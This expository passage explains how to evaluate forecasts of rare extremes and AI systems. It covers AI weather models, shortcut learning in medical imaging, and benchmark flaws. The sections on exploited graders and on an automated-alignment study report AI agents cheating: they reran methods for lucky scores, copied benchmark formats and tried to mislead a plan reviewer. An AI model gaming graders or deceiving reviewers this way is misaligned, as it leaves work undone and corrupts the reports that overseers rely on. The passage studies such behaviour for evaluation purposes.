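Lerch and colleagues applied this score to the simulation, putting all the weight on values above the threshold for the highest 5% of outcomes. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, so the two were again ranked correctly. The forecaster who knew only the long-run average scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecaster. In the economic study, the flexible model again did best in most comparisons, but the statistical evidence that it was better was generally weaker than with the ordinary CRPS.

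### When no disaster comes

Threshold weighting stops forecasters from gaining by exaggerating, but it cannot make up for a lack of extreme events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each day, and an evaluator tests two forecasters for 100 days. One correctly gives a probability of 0.002 every day and the other says 0. There is an 82% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case the forecaster who said 0 gets the better Brier score.

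Lerch and colleagues found this in simulated tests, each using 100 outcomes from a distribution in which very high values are more common than in a normal distribution. One forecaster stated a normal distribution, which made extremes too unlikely. The other stated an equal mixture of the normal distribution and the true one, which any proper score should favour on average. As they raised the threshold, the threshold-weighted CRPS detected the better forecaster less often, eventually almost never, and favoured the worse one more often. Once the threshold is higher than every outcome in the sample, the score depends only on how much probability each forecaster puts above it, so the forecaster who puts less there scores better.

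Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happened favours alarmists, while scoring forecasts of extremes over a period without disasters favours people who deny the risk. An evaluator testing an AI system that watches for a rare failure could make either mistake, depending on whether the failure happened to occur during the test.

Ordinary cases can be the better source of evidence even when the evaluator cares only about extremes. Subtracting one forecaster's total logarithmic score from another's gives the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the measure of evidence used earlier for a single success. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that if one of two stated distributions is true, no test can identify it more reliably than one based on the likelihood ratio for all the data. In some of the simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests with the unweighted logarithmic score were much better at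 finding the right forecaster than tests with weighted scores.

But the theorem assumes that one of the forecasters is right about the whole distribution. A system could predict ordinary cases extremely well but fail on extreme ones, and an average over all cases would hide the failure. This is the main worry about AI weather models.

### Three studies of record-breaking weather

Physics-based weather models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and many now make smaller errors on average than physics-based models while using a fraction of the computing power. It is less clear whether they can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data.

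Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, concluded that the AI models they tested were worse than physics-based models at forecasting these extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, concluded that newer AI models were better than numerical models at forecasting record-breaking heat. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that which type of model does better depends on the score used to evaluate the forecasts. Biegert's co-authors include Zhongwei Zhang, who led the first study, and Sebastian Lerch, who led the work on the forecaster's dilemma.

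All three studies compare AI models with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES is the centre's single high-resolution forecast. The centre's IFS ensemble is 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, so the share that predict an event serves as the event's probability. The studies check forecasts against either ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid, or the HRES analysis, the estimate of current conditions that HRES starts from.

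| | Zhang and colleagues | Wessel and colleagues | Biegert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi (one forecast each) | GenCast, WeatherNext 2 (ensembles) | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora (one forecast each) |
| Physics-based model | HRES | IFS ensemble | HRES |
| Events | Heat, cold and wind records in 2018 and 2020 | Heat records in 2022 | Heat, cold and wind records in 2022 |
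| Reference data | ERA5 for the AI models, HRES analysis for HRES | HRES analysis, with checks against ERA5 and weather stations | HRES analysis |
| Main scores | Root mean square error on records | Brier score and threshold-weighted CRPS on all cases | Three squared-error and CRPS variants |
| Result | HRES was better | AI models were better | The ranking changed with the score |

All three studies define a record as a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, and Wessel and colleagues also match the hour of the day. Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, but each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many of them.

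### The case against the AI models

Most of the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested had smaller errors than HRES over all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Its advantage was largest at short lead times. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

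The study's main score covers only cases in which a record occurred, so it is open to the forecaster's dilemma. The simulation suggests that even a perfect forecaster would show the same growing underestimation. The three AI models each give one value, and developers often train such models to minimize squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the average of all possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst of them.

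Zhang and colleagues were aware of the dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they kept only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still had smaller errors. This test avoids selecting cases by outcome, but it leaves out every case in which only one of the two models forecast a record.

Their test of how well the models identified records is a better reply. They shifted each model's forecasts up or down so that it predicted records more or less often. At each setting, they calculated what share of the records it caught and what share of its predicted records came true. When the models caught the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's predictions came true. A forecaster could not win this test by predicting too many records, because false alarms count against it, so the dilemma doesn't undermine the whole case for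 HRES.

### How much a false alarm should cost

Biegert and colleagues tested HRES and the AI models on the same forecasts from 2022, with the same reference data. They pooled forecasts from one to ten days ahead. Their error rates for heat imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred:

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
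| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught the most records and raised by far the most false alarms. It predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and about the right number of cold and wind records. The AI models predicted too few of all three.

A squared error calculated only for actual records ignores the last column, and HRES generally did best on it. Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts every case. For a forecast x, an outcome y and a heat record t, it is

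(y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊

where the subscript plus means that any negative value in the brackets becomes 0. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C when the temperature reaches 41°C gets a penalty of 1. A forecast of 41°C when it reaches only 39°C gets a penalty of 3. On this score HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty for heat records, while misses made up 58% of Aurora's.

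Neither score is enough to decide which model is better for issuing warnings. One ignores false alarms, and the other can penalize them three times as heavily as misses. For most dangerous events, it makes more sense to penalize misses more heavily, and Ebert and Milne made this a requirement. The counts in the table show that for every 100 heat records, HRES caught about 26 more than Aurora and raised about 88 more false alarms. If people acted on every predicted record, HRES would be the better choice when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

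Even this comparison assumes that people take the forecasts literally. A weather service that knew Aurora's forecasts were not extreme enough could issue a warning whenever Aurora came within a degree or two of the record. Biegert and colleagues' third score allows for this by converting each model's forecasts into probabilities, based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model, before calculating the threshold-weighted CRPS. On this score, HRES no longer had a consistent advantage. Aurora did best on heat records ten days ahead, and both Aurora and GraphCast beat HRES on cold records at medium to long lead times.

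A separate analysis also found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. Most of the differences came from how the forecasts expressed that information. But the conversion uses the same 2022 data it is tested on, so it measures how good the forecasts could be after an ideal correction. A forecasting service would have to work out the correction from earlier years.

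### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Wessel and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare a model that predicts an average with one that simulates a single possible future. They instead compared ensembles with ensembles and scored every case, whether or not a record occurred. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower (better) than the IFS ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. The AI models also did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS at every lead time from 12 hours to five days.

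Weather services usually correct the raw IFS ensemble statistically before using it. Wessel and colleagues tried a simple correction based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and it lowered the Brier score for record heat by 14%. The AI models still did better, though weather services use more elaborate corrections.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the raw IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. The corrected IFS ensemble did about as well, at 9–16%, but partly because it predicted too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 it predicted. Counting missed records also covers only the disasters that happened, so it didn't reveal this overprediction, which the Brier score could detect.

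Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's earlier success partly to its being a single simulation, which is not smoothed towards an average. That explanation seems incomplete. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, a random draw from the perfect forecaster's distribution would, on average, fall short of an extreme outcome by as much as the perfect forecast does, and it would be higher than the perfect forecast only half the time. HRES, however, was higher than the average of the IFS ensemble for more than 80% of heat records. Its tendency to predict too many heat records could plausibly have contributed, as could the reference data, which Biegert and colleagues say may slightly favour HRES because they come from the same system.

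The choice of reference data also affects the results of Wessel and colleagues. For 2022 they counted 795,818 heat records in the HRES analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 cases were records in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference, the IFS ensemble beat both AI models on the Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models had given high probabilities to many records that appear only in the HRES analysis, and these counted as false alarms against ERA5. In a test on 2020, an older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS ensemble when ERA5 was the reference, but did worst of all when the HRES analysis was the reference.

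So the AI models had partly learned the peculiarities of one dataset. To find out how much this mattered, Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against temperatures from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models were again more accurate than the IFS ensemble, but by a smaller margin. Three days ahead, the Brier score for records was 10% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 7% lower for GenCast than for the IFS ensemble. At three and a half days, when it is daytime over most of the world's land, the differences were 19% and 16%. Station readings also feed into both gridded datasets, so they are not a fully independent check, but nobody had trained the AI models on them directly.

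The three studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues showed that people should not take a single forecast from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or Fuxi at face value when a record is possible. Wessel and colleagues showed that two newer AI ensembles gave better probabilities of record heat than the physics-based ensemble of 2022. They tested one year and one variable, so it is still uncertain whether the result holds for cold, wind or rain. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

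### One hurricane and a season of storms

Judging a forecasting model by one disaster can hide its false alarms, and the temptation to judge this way is especially strong with hurricanes. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, would be a natural storm to rank models by, because it became so destructive. A model that predicts rapid strengthening for every storm would score well on Melissa, and its false alarms would appear only in its forecasts for storms that stayed weak.

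A single storm can also give the wrong ranking by chance. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, with GenCast and the IFS ensemble on tropical cyclones from around the world in 2025. For each storm, they used the positions forecast by an ensemble's members to map where the storm was likely to be, then calculated the logarithmic score for its actual position.

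Of the 53 selected storms, 41 had enough usable forecasts from all the models. WeatherNext 2 beat the IFS ensemble on about 90% of these, or roughly 37. Anyone who judged the models by one of the other four would have reached the opposite conclusion. One storm is even less informative when the models are closer in skill. In the team's test on storms from 2021 to 2023, an earlier version of GenCast beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of 106 storms, so judging by one storm would have given the wrong ranking about one time in three.

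The best model for a storm's position may not be the best for its strength. In 2025 both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data on average. For a town in a hurricane's path, the AI models would have been more accurate about whether the storm would arrive but less accurate about how strong its winds would be. Naming one best model for the season would hide this difference.

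The position scores also leave out forecasts in which the storm never appeared. An ensemble member was scored only if it contained a cyclone that matched the real one, as did 79% of members for WeatherNext 2, 78% for GenCast and 66% for the IFS ensemble. A model could therefore miss a storm in many of its members and still score well on the rest.

Even the full set of 53 storms was selected by outcome, since Chalumeau and colleagues included only cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots, the minimum for a hurricane. They point out that checking whether a model gives the right probability of a cyclone would also require cases in which none occurred. Their results are good evidence of how well each model predicts a hurricane's path once it has formed, but they cannot show how often each model predicts hurricanes that never form.

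## How systems pass tests by shortcuts

Even a fair score over a complete set of cases can suggest an ability the system doesn't have. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a small neural network, a program that learns a rule from labelled examples, trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. It did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned to sort the pictures by position.

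Shortcuts like this survive because of how developers usually build tests. Some feature, such as position, predicts the right answer in the training data. Training rewards right answers whatever produces them, so a rule based on position does as well as one based on shape. Developers then test the system on a random sample held back from the same data, so the test contains the same correlation. A system that uses position and a system that uses shape therefore give the same answer to every test picture and get the same score. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and even ten thousand more pictures from the same source would not change it.

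Most correlations in real data have exceptions, which can show whether a system relies on the correlation. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when a cow is on a beach. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures, and the presence of grass gives the right answer in 900 of them. A system that looks only for grass scores 90%, and so does a system that looks at the animal and recognises it nine times out of ten. But on the 100 pictures where the grass misleads, the first system gets none right and the second gets about 90. The total scores don't show this difference, and an evaluator would have to suspect grass to think of scoring those pictures separately. If a test has too few exceptions, evaluators can make their own by altering cases.

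Collecting more data doesn't reliably help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets have systematic biases, many of which reflect the world itself, where cows spend most of their time on grass.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A test can favour a shortcut or merely fail to rule one out. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that favours one. A skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so getting the best possible score on those photographs required using the ink.

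They are mainly concerned with the other situation, which they call underspecification. Many systems would score equally well on the test, but only some of them would have the intended ability, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, a population of N people has S who can still catch the disease and I who are infectious. If β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days that a person stays infectious, the number of infectious people changes at the rate

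dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

At the start almost everyone can catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Forecasters can estimate this difference from early data, but not β or D separately. For example, growth of 0.1 a day fits a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 as well as one with β = 1.1 and D = 1. In a city of a million people, the first disease would peak at about 153,000 people infectious at once and the second at about 4,300. Forecasters who assumed the first disease would have almost the same record for the first weeks as those who assumed the second, so that record would be of very little use in judging who was right about the peak.

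D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one network on the same pictures, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated pictures.

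They also trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave probabilities that were about equally well calibrated on every familiar camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

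These networks are old and small by current standards, but the experiment matters for anyone who approves a system based on a test. If a hospital tests one copy and the developer later supplies a retrained copy with the same score, the hospital cannot assume the two will behave alike with a new camera.

### COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

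They used two datasets:

| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from figures in scientific publications and from websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I resembles the data the earlier groups used. All of its positive X-rays come from one source and all of its negative X-rays from another, so anything that reveals the source also reveals the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. They expected Dataset II to be less confounded because both its sources were in the same region.

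DeGrave and colleagues measured their networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive X-ray a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. Accuracy would mislead here, as it did for Finley's tornado forecasts, because 99.6% of the X-rays in Dataset I are negative. The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on X-rays from the other dataset, so they lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The drop occurred whether they were trained on Dataset I or Dataset II.

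DeGrave and colleagues checked two explanations that would have made this drop less worrying. The first was that complex networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models had the same problem. The second was that the positive cases were harder to recognise in Dataset II, because doctors had diagnosed them by laboratory tests and some may have shown no sign of disease on the X-ray. The gap remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

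They then looked for the features that the networks relied on. One method was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, arrows and other annotations, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers and the position of the patients' shoulders differed between the positive and negative sources.

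To check whether the markers mattered, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect only 4 times in 1,000. The estimate for the positive patient fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so other features were enough to keep that answer the same. These figures come from one pair of X-rays, but they show how strongly a network can respond to something with no medical meaning.

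Testing at an outside hospital doesn't catch every shortcut, because some work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, at both the original hospitals and new ones. If COVID-19 was more common in one sex in both places, a network could use sex to score above chance without finding any sign of disease. The team concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from detecting COVID-19 itself. That is plausible but partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared at outside hospitals, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that still worked.

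The study also shows that a few correct diagnoses would have revealed little. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek explained that a system might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

### Medical shortcuts since then

Researchers have since developed ways to search a dataset for particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, that property predicts the diagnosis. Sharpness and contrast both predicted it in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method tests only the properties researchers choose to check, so a negative result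 would not rule out other shortcuts, such as a difference in how patients stood.

Careful data curation has not stopped systems from learning shortcuts. *RoentMod*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, lists several established causes. Networks can use markers that identify a hospital or ward, estimate a patient's age and sex from the image, or detect a pacemaker or tube.

Another 2026 study, *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, measured how the effect of such a shortcut varies with its correlation with disease. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into the body and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off. Each device leaves traces in its images. The networks in the study were trained to detect peripheral artery disease on data in which one device had examined more of the ill patients than the other.

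The study measures the link between device and disease with the phi coefficient, φ, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the device reveals the diagnosis completely. Suppose half of the patients are ill and each of two devices examines half of the patients. A φ of −0.5 then means that 75% of the patients on one device are ill and 25% on the other. Someone who guessed the diagnosis from the device alone would be right 75% of the time. The same rule would be right 100% of the time if φ changed to −1, 50% if it changed to 0, and 25% if it changed to +0.5.

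The real classifier followed this pattern. After training with φ at −0.5, it did well on test data where the link between device and disease was at least as strong in the same direction, but its AUC dropped sharply on other test data. A classifier trained on data without this link was stable on every test set. So balancing the data can remove a shortcut that researchers know about. However, the biased classifier would have looked good on a test with the original correlation.

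### Memorised answers and faulty tests

Current language models have further ways to pass a test without the intended ability. They learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test itself. Many also work as agents, using tools and taking actions that can affect the test.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The system has to repair the software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct repairs.

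OpenAI chose these problems because models had failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty.

Memorisation lets a system pass without being able to solve the problem, and a faulty test can fail a system that has solved it. Together they can make a pass evidence against competence. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. A competent programmer would probably choose another name and fail, whereas a system that remembers the published fix would pass. If the programmer passes such problems 10% of the time and the memorising system 90%, each pass multiplies the odds of memorisation over competence by nine. A very high score on a benchmark with many such problems should therefore make evaluators more suspicious.

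### Exploited graders

An agent may also find a weakness in the program that grades it. It then gets a pass without doing the task, much as a student might who found a way to edit the marks. (A grader that checks only the final answer has a different weakness, since invalid reasoning can still lead to a correct answer.)

Evaluators who detect shortcuts have to decide how to count those runs, and the decision can greatly change the result. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

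Suppose a system attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves three as intended, fails three, and exploits the grader in the other four.

| How the four cheating runs count | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 3 of 10, or 30% | Below 50 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | About 50 hours |
| As successes | 7 of 10, or 70% | Above 50 hours |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the system could not have solved those tasks honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was easier. Leaving the runs out assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the other six, which overstates its ability if it tends to cheat on the hardest tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well it can pass, honestly or not.

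The most useful figure depends on the decision. A company that wants the work done should count cheating as failure, because a run that fools the grader leaves the work undone. Someone who wants to know the most a system might be capable of has reason to look at the higher figures too. Anyone who publishes only one of the three should say how they counted cheating.

### Leaked outcomes

Researchers often test language models as forecasters by asking about events that have already happened, a method called backtesting. It is tempting for rare disasters because nobody has to wait years for the next one, but the model may have access to the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that researchers should be cautious about claims that language models forecast as well as people or better, partly because such information can leak into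 the test in many ways.

Suppose an evaluator tells a model to assume it is early October 2025 and asks for the probability that a major hurricane will hit Jamaica that month. If the model's training data include reports about Hurricane Melissa, a high probability may come from those reports, even if the model doesn't mention them. If the model can search the web, an article from November could reveal the answer. The problem is likely to be worse for disasters than for ordinary weather, because people write much more about storms that destroy towns than about storms that weaken at sea. A model with access to the outcomes could therefore appear especially good at predicting catastrophes.

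The choice of questions can also give away answers. Suppose forecasters were asked in 2024 whether a hurricane would hit each of several cities before 2030, and an evaluator in 2026 keeps only the questions that already have an answer. Because a "no" cannot be confirmed until 2030, every remaining question has the answer "yes". This is another form of the forecaster's dilemma, in which the timing of the evaluation selects for disasters.

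The safest remedy is to record forecasts before the events occur. But for a hurricane that strikes one season in 50, this yields too few cases, which is the problem that made backtesting attractive. An evaluator can also test the model on past events that occurred after its training data ends and block later web pages, but has to trust that the stated end date is right and that the block has no gaps.

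Paleka and colleagues are also concerned that, even without any leak, it is difficult to infer from a model's test performance how well it will forecast in the real world.

### Repeated submission to a noisy scorer

A system can get a high score by luck if it is allowed enough attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which this happened. The researchers asked AI agents to invent training methods that would make other, mostly smaller, models less prone to faults such as deception. The agents trained a model with each method, submitted it to a separate scoring program, and saw the results on a leaderboard.

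A monitoring system then searched the agents' records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed what it flagged. Thirty-nine of 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating, and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method to try for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases the agent made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

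Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. The study did not report any of the 39 as its method for any fault. However, the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitoring found, and the same model that powered the agents also reviewed the flagged cases. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system that tried harder could manipulate the evaluation or report only its best runs.

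Repeating a run works because the best of several noisy scores is usually higher than the true average. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of five runs will be about 3.5 points too high, and the best of 150 will be about 8 points too high.

If an agent honestly tries 150 different methods that are all equally good, the winner's score will also be about 8 points too high, so catching agents that repeat runs doesn't remove this bias. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the bias in their comparison with human researchers, where the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

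A fresh test shows whether a method helps, as long as nobody uses that test to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods helped, even if the gains on the leaderboard were inflated.

### When a shortcut is a legitimate method

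Using an unexpected cue isn't always a fault. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. Smell is a good method for a rat that wants to get through a maze, and it was a shortcut only because the researchers wanted to learn about colour vision.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Evaluators can more practically ask whether the cue will still hold where people use the system. Ink around skin lesions won't be a reliable cue if the system examines patients before a doctor has marked anything. A forecaster in real use cannot read next month's news. A remembered repair is useful if the same fault recurs, but not for a new one. In the photoacoustic study, the device was a useful clue only while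 the same device was still used for more of the ill patients.

Age is a harder case. In the Allen School article, DeGrave imagines a system that recognises an elderly patient on an X-ray and infers a higher risk of COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. He says that this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a physician would expect the finding to come from signs of disease in the image.

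A physician who expects a system to provide new evidence may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient's odds of having the disease are 1 to 9 before anyone considers age, and being elderly triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the system then reports a raised risk based only on the patient's age, and the physician treats this as new evidence that triples the odds again, the probability becomes 50%. Age is an accurate cue and will remain one at the next hospital, but the physician still reaches the wrong conclusion. Using age is legitimate if the people who rely on the system know that it does so.

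A cue can also work for years and then fail in the rare case that matters most. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal marker on the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. While those rates stay the same, knowing the hospital helps predict a patient's risk, although it cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. But if an outbreak began at a hospital that normally had few cases, the cue would keep the detector's estimates low even as more patients became ill.

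## Checking the steps as well as the answer

A grader that checks only final answers will pass a solution that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument. Process-based verification checks the steps that led to a result, as well as or instead of the final answer. Researchers have studied it mostly in mathematics, where people can usually agree whether a step follows from the ones before it.

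Checking the steps matters most when nobody can check the answer directly. If a system claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying, no matter how the system found the factors. But if it claims to have proved an open conjecture, the proof is the only reason to believe the claim.

### A right answer from an invalid step

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give a very short example of invalid reasoning with a correct answer. The problem is to simplify 16/64, and the solution has three steps:

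1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. The top and the bottom both contain a 6, so cancel the 6s.
3. That leaves 1/4.

An answer-only grader compares 1/4 with the answer key and passes the solution, while a step-by-step grader accepts step 1 but fails the solution because step 2 cancels the 6s. Cancelling is valid for a number that multiplies both the top and the bottom, but the 6 here is only a digit, since 16 is 10 + 6 and 64 is 60 + 4. A valid solution would divide both numbers by 16.

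The same rule turns 26/64 into 2/4, but the right answer is 13/32. Of the 252 fractions below 1 that use three different non-zero digits, with the last digit of the top repeated as the first digit of the bottom, the rule works for only four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A grader that checks only the answer would catch the mistake on almost any other fraction, but would miss it if the test's only question were 16/64. A grader that checks the steps catches it from that question alone, which is a great advantage when a task offers only one case.

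### The early case for checking steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that developers should supervise how AI systems work, not only what they produce. They pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work without having seen many similar telescopes succeed. The engineers trusted it because its parts and deployment plan were well understood.

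Ought gave two main reasons for preferring process. Outcomes arrive too late to be useful for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, and a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure of success. The approach depends on breaking a long task into short ones that people can judge separately. Ought conceded that training a whole system on a single measure can almost always improve that measure, so developers will feel pressure to abandon steps that people understand.

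*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school word problems. One language model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, and another was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each model attempted every problem 96 times, and its most common answer was taken as final. The error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the first model and 22.3% for the second. But when the answer was right, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's.

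The raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if it included only errors that both raters marked, and 31.7% if it included errors that either one marked.

The best system in the study had faulty steps in 3.4% of its right answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. It was trained to imitate human solutions and used a reward model, a program that scores solutions, trained only on whether final answers were right. Yet the reward model's scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the labels used to train it. On easy problems, then, a grader trained only on final answers can learn something about which steps are sound, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset.

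In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) moved to harder competition problems. They trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct, on human labels for 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a solution with 20 steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores only 0.67.

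Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each problem and used the process reward model to select one. The selected solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, it had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when a reward model trained on final answers made the selection and 61.3% when the most common answer was used. So checking steps helps to find right answers. The researchers graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the experiment can't show how many had sound reasoning.

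### How often right answers rest on unsound reasoning

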